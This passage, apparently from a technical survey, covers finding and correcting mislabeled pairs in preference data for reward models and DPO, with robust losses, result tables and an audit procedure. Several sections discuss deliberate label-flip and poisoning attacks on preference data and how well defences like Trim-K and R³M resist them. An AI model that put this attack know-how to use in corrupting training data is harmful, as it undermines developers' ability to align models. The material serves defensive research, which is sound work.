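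A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave a similar but less consistent result. OLMo2-7B scored 84.1 percent on HarmBench, a safety test, and removing either influential set lowered this to 82.5 percent. Rewriting the responses in the helpful set to comply with requests lowered the score to 41.6 percent, compared with 63.1 percent for rewriting random examples. On a test of harmful jailbreak prompts, the same two changes gave scores of 33.4 and 34.6 percent, so the choice of examples hardly mattered.

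A failed removal test is weak evidence that an influence ranking is useless, because many other examples may reinforce the same behavior as the deleted one. Rewriting an example, by contrast, adds a new, consistent signal. But successful rewriting does not validate the leave-one-out estimates, because the influence formula predicts the effects of deletion and reweighting, and those predictions failed.

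The ranking may have worked partly by finding prompts on the right subject, but this cannot be the full explanation, because examples selected with a probe for unanswerable questions were less effective at strengthening abstention. A developer should test an attribution method on the kind of change they intend to make.

No published study appears to have tried influence-guided rewriting on a reward model. In principle, it can do more than removal or reversal, which only cancel or turn around the pair's push along the margin gradient g. Replacing the preferred response y with y′ can point the push in a new direction, because it changes g by

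∇r(x, y′) − ∇r(x, y).

If a response in a flagged pair is rewritten, someone has to judge the new pair, because the original label was a judgment about the old response. If one language model rewrites only the preferred responses, the reward model may also learn to reward patterns typical of the language model's output, as happened with sycophancy in DPO.

### Limiting a pair's weight through the loss

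Under the standard loss, a pair's push on the model is 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin. At a margin of −4, the push is 0.98 of its maximum, so a wrong label still affects training at nearly full strength when the model scores the pair strongly the other way. Other losses change this push.

Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. The loss and the push are

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m) and 1 − ε − σ(m).

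Label smoothing mainly limits the influence of pairs that the model already ranks as labeled, because a pair's gradient reaches zero when the model gives the labeled preference a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is the weight placed on the opposite label. Wang and colleagues found that smoothing helped reward models trained on the strongest preferences, where the standard loss soon falls to zero and the model learns surface patterns.

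Robust DPO uses a debiased loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε), where ℓ(m) = −log σ(m).

If labels flip at random with probability ε, the average of this loss equals the standard loss on the correct labels. The push is

[(1 − ε)(1 − σ(m)) + ε σ(m)] / (1 − 2ε).

This makes a contradicted pair push slightly harder. The correction comes from the pairs the model already ranks as labeled, which also keep pushing. With ε = 0.1, a contradicted pair can outweigh one of these by at most nine to one. The loss also falls without limit as the margin grows, so training needs early stopping or a penalty on large scores.

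Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as outliers. Their method, R³M, gives each pair a correction δ ≥ 0 and minimizes

−log σ(m + δ) + λδ.

The best correction is max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0), which caps each pair's push, 1 − σ(m), at λ. The combined push of many bad pairs can still exceed λ.

Learned weighting multiplies each pair's push by a weight. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses the weight σ(am + b), where a small network sets a and b for each pair from its implicit rewards. The paper also tests the simpler weight σ(m). The table compares the push under each loss, with a reversed label for reference. A negative push narrows the margin.

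| Treatment | Margin −4 | Margin 0 | Margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Debiased loss, ε = 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Outlier correction, λ = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Weight σ(m) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Reversed label, standard loss | −0.02 | −0.50 | −0.98 |

Weights based on margins risk reducing the effect of a minority view without anyone reading the pair. They can also penalize correct pairs once the model has fitted the wrong ones, which is how high-loss removal failed against poisoning.

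### Random flips and chosen flips

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO after flipping 20, 30 or 40 percent of labels at random. Their method needs neither a known noise rate nor trusted labels. It adjusts the weights so that the model's preference stays the same when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. The table shows wins minus losses against standard DPO, in percentage points.

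| Method | Summaries, 20% | Summaries, 40% | Dialogue, 20% | Dialogue, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | −22 | −15 | −21 | −9 |
| Debiased loss | +33 | +41 | +25 | +22 |
| Weight σ(m) | +44 | +37 | +45 | +20 |
| Learned weights | +48 | +50 | +45 | +24 |

The simple weight produced much of the gain. On summaries with 20 percent of labels flipped, the learned weights averaged 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogue with 40 percent flipped, they averaged 0.52 and 0.50, so the method barely distinguished them. A consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, would probably survive translation of the prompt, so the results are weak evidence about how the method handles deliberately chosen flips.

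*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and lets training reverse labels. It estimates weights for three possibilities: the label is correct, the label is flipped, or the pair is a tie. It then uses these weights to mix the standard loss, the reversed loss and a loss that shrinks the margin. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for the next-best method. On one small test, PLC-DPO trained with 30 percent of labels flipped at random beat DPO trained on clean data 61.9 percent of the time.

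In an ablation of PLC-DPO on one model, the average win rate was 59.0 percent for the full method, 53.4 percent with downweighting alone and 51.6 percent without the option to reverse. PLC-DPO reverses a pair only partially and can treat it differently later in training, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Yeh and Li's. Its weights don't reliably identify errors. When the researchers flipped 5 percent of labels, the flipped state received 26.5 percent of the total weight. Some of that may reflect errors already in the data, but the method also compares each margin with the running average, so a correct pair with a small positive margin can look flipped.

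Trim-K, from *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), removes the K pairs whose flips could shift the gradient most, whether or not anyone has altered them. This guarantees a limit on how far up to K flips chosen by an attacker can move the gradient from its value on the full clean data. In DPO with log-linear policies, a pair's potential shift is β times the length of the difference between the two responses' features. The same calculation applies to a linear reward head.

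How much Trim-K helped depended on the attack. With 48,000 of 160,000 labels flipped, it reduced the divergence between the policy and the clean one from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, which were exactly the pairs Trim-K removed. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, it reduced the divergence by only 9 percent, from 0.130 to 0.118, with the same regularization in both cases. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the loss of clean data could outweigh the benefit.

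| Method | What the developer must supply | Flips covered |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Noise rate | Random |
| Debiased loss | Noise rate | Random |
| R³M | A tuned λ | Deliberate flips in theory, if sparse |
| Learned weights | No noise rate | Tested on random flips |
| PLC-DPO | No noise rate, but several settings | Tested mainly on random flips |
| Trim-K | Upper limit on the number of flips | Any set within the limit, for log-linear policies |

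R³M's theory gives every response its own score, unlike a neural reward model. Bukharin and colleagues also tested small reward models for simulated robots. When they flipped the quarter of labels with the clearest correct answers, R³M raised performance from 9 to 21 percent of what the true reward achieved on one task and from 21 to 26 percent on another, which is still poor.

Cleaning is still useful when training with a robust loss. In Yeh and Li's experiments, a noise-robust version of DPO scored below standard DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. Removing the pairs whose labels most public reward models contradicted improved the robust version's score on all four.

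### An order of work for an audit

No study has tested a complete audit from start to finish, but the evidence supports this order:

1. Remove duplicates and any overlap with the validation data, while keeping independent judgments of the same two responses. Record each pair's labeler and source.
2. Run a cheap first pass with held-out reward margins or several public reward models. Yeh and Li found that a single AI judge often keeps pairs in which both responses are harmful, because it has to pick one, while several models tend to split their votes.
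3. Choose 50 to 100 trusted pairs from the same source that expose the suspected problem, and reserve others for the final test. Compute influence on the first set. A smaller model may be enough for a shortlist, since Luo and colleagues' rankings from a one-billion-parameter model generally beat random selection on three other models.
4. Have people review the top of the list without seeing the labels, with options for a tie and for two bad responses. Remove pairs with unusable prompts or responses, reverse labels that reviewers agree are wrong, and keep genuine disagreements. If a share p of labelers chose the response marked as preferred, a soft label gives the pair a push of p − σ(m), which stops when the model matches their level of agreement.
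5. Retrain on the edited data, on the original data, and on data with the same number of random pairs removed, using several seeds for each.

The share of pairs to remove also needs testing. Yeh and Li suggest 20 to 30 percent, but on UltraFeedback, removing anywhere from 10 to 40 percent of pairs by reward margin lowered the average reward.

Overall accuracy is an insensitive measure for the final comparison. In *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapping 10 percent of labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so correcting that many errors might raise it by no more. Five runs per version could reliably detect only differences above about 1.4 points, given the seed variation that Melikidze and colleagues measured. The reserved pairs should therefore include examples of both the targeted problem and its opposite, such as good short answers and good long ones.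 If random removal works just as well, the developer should try leaving out whole sources next.
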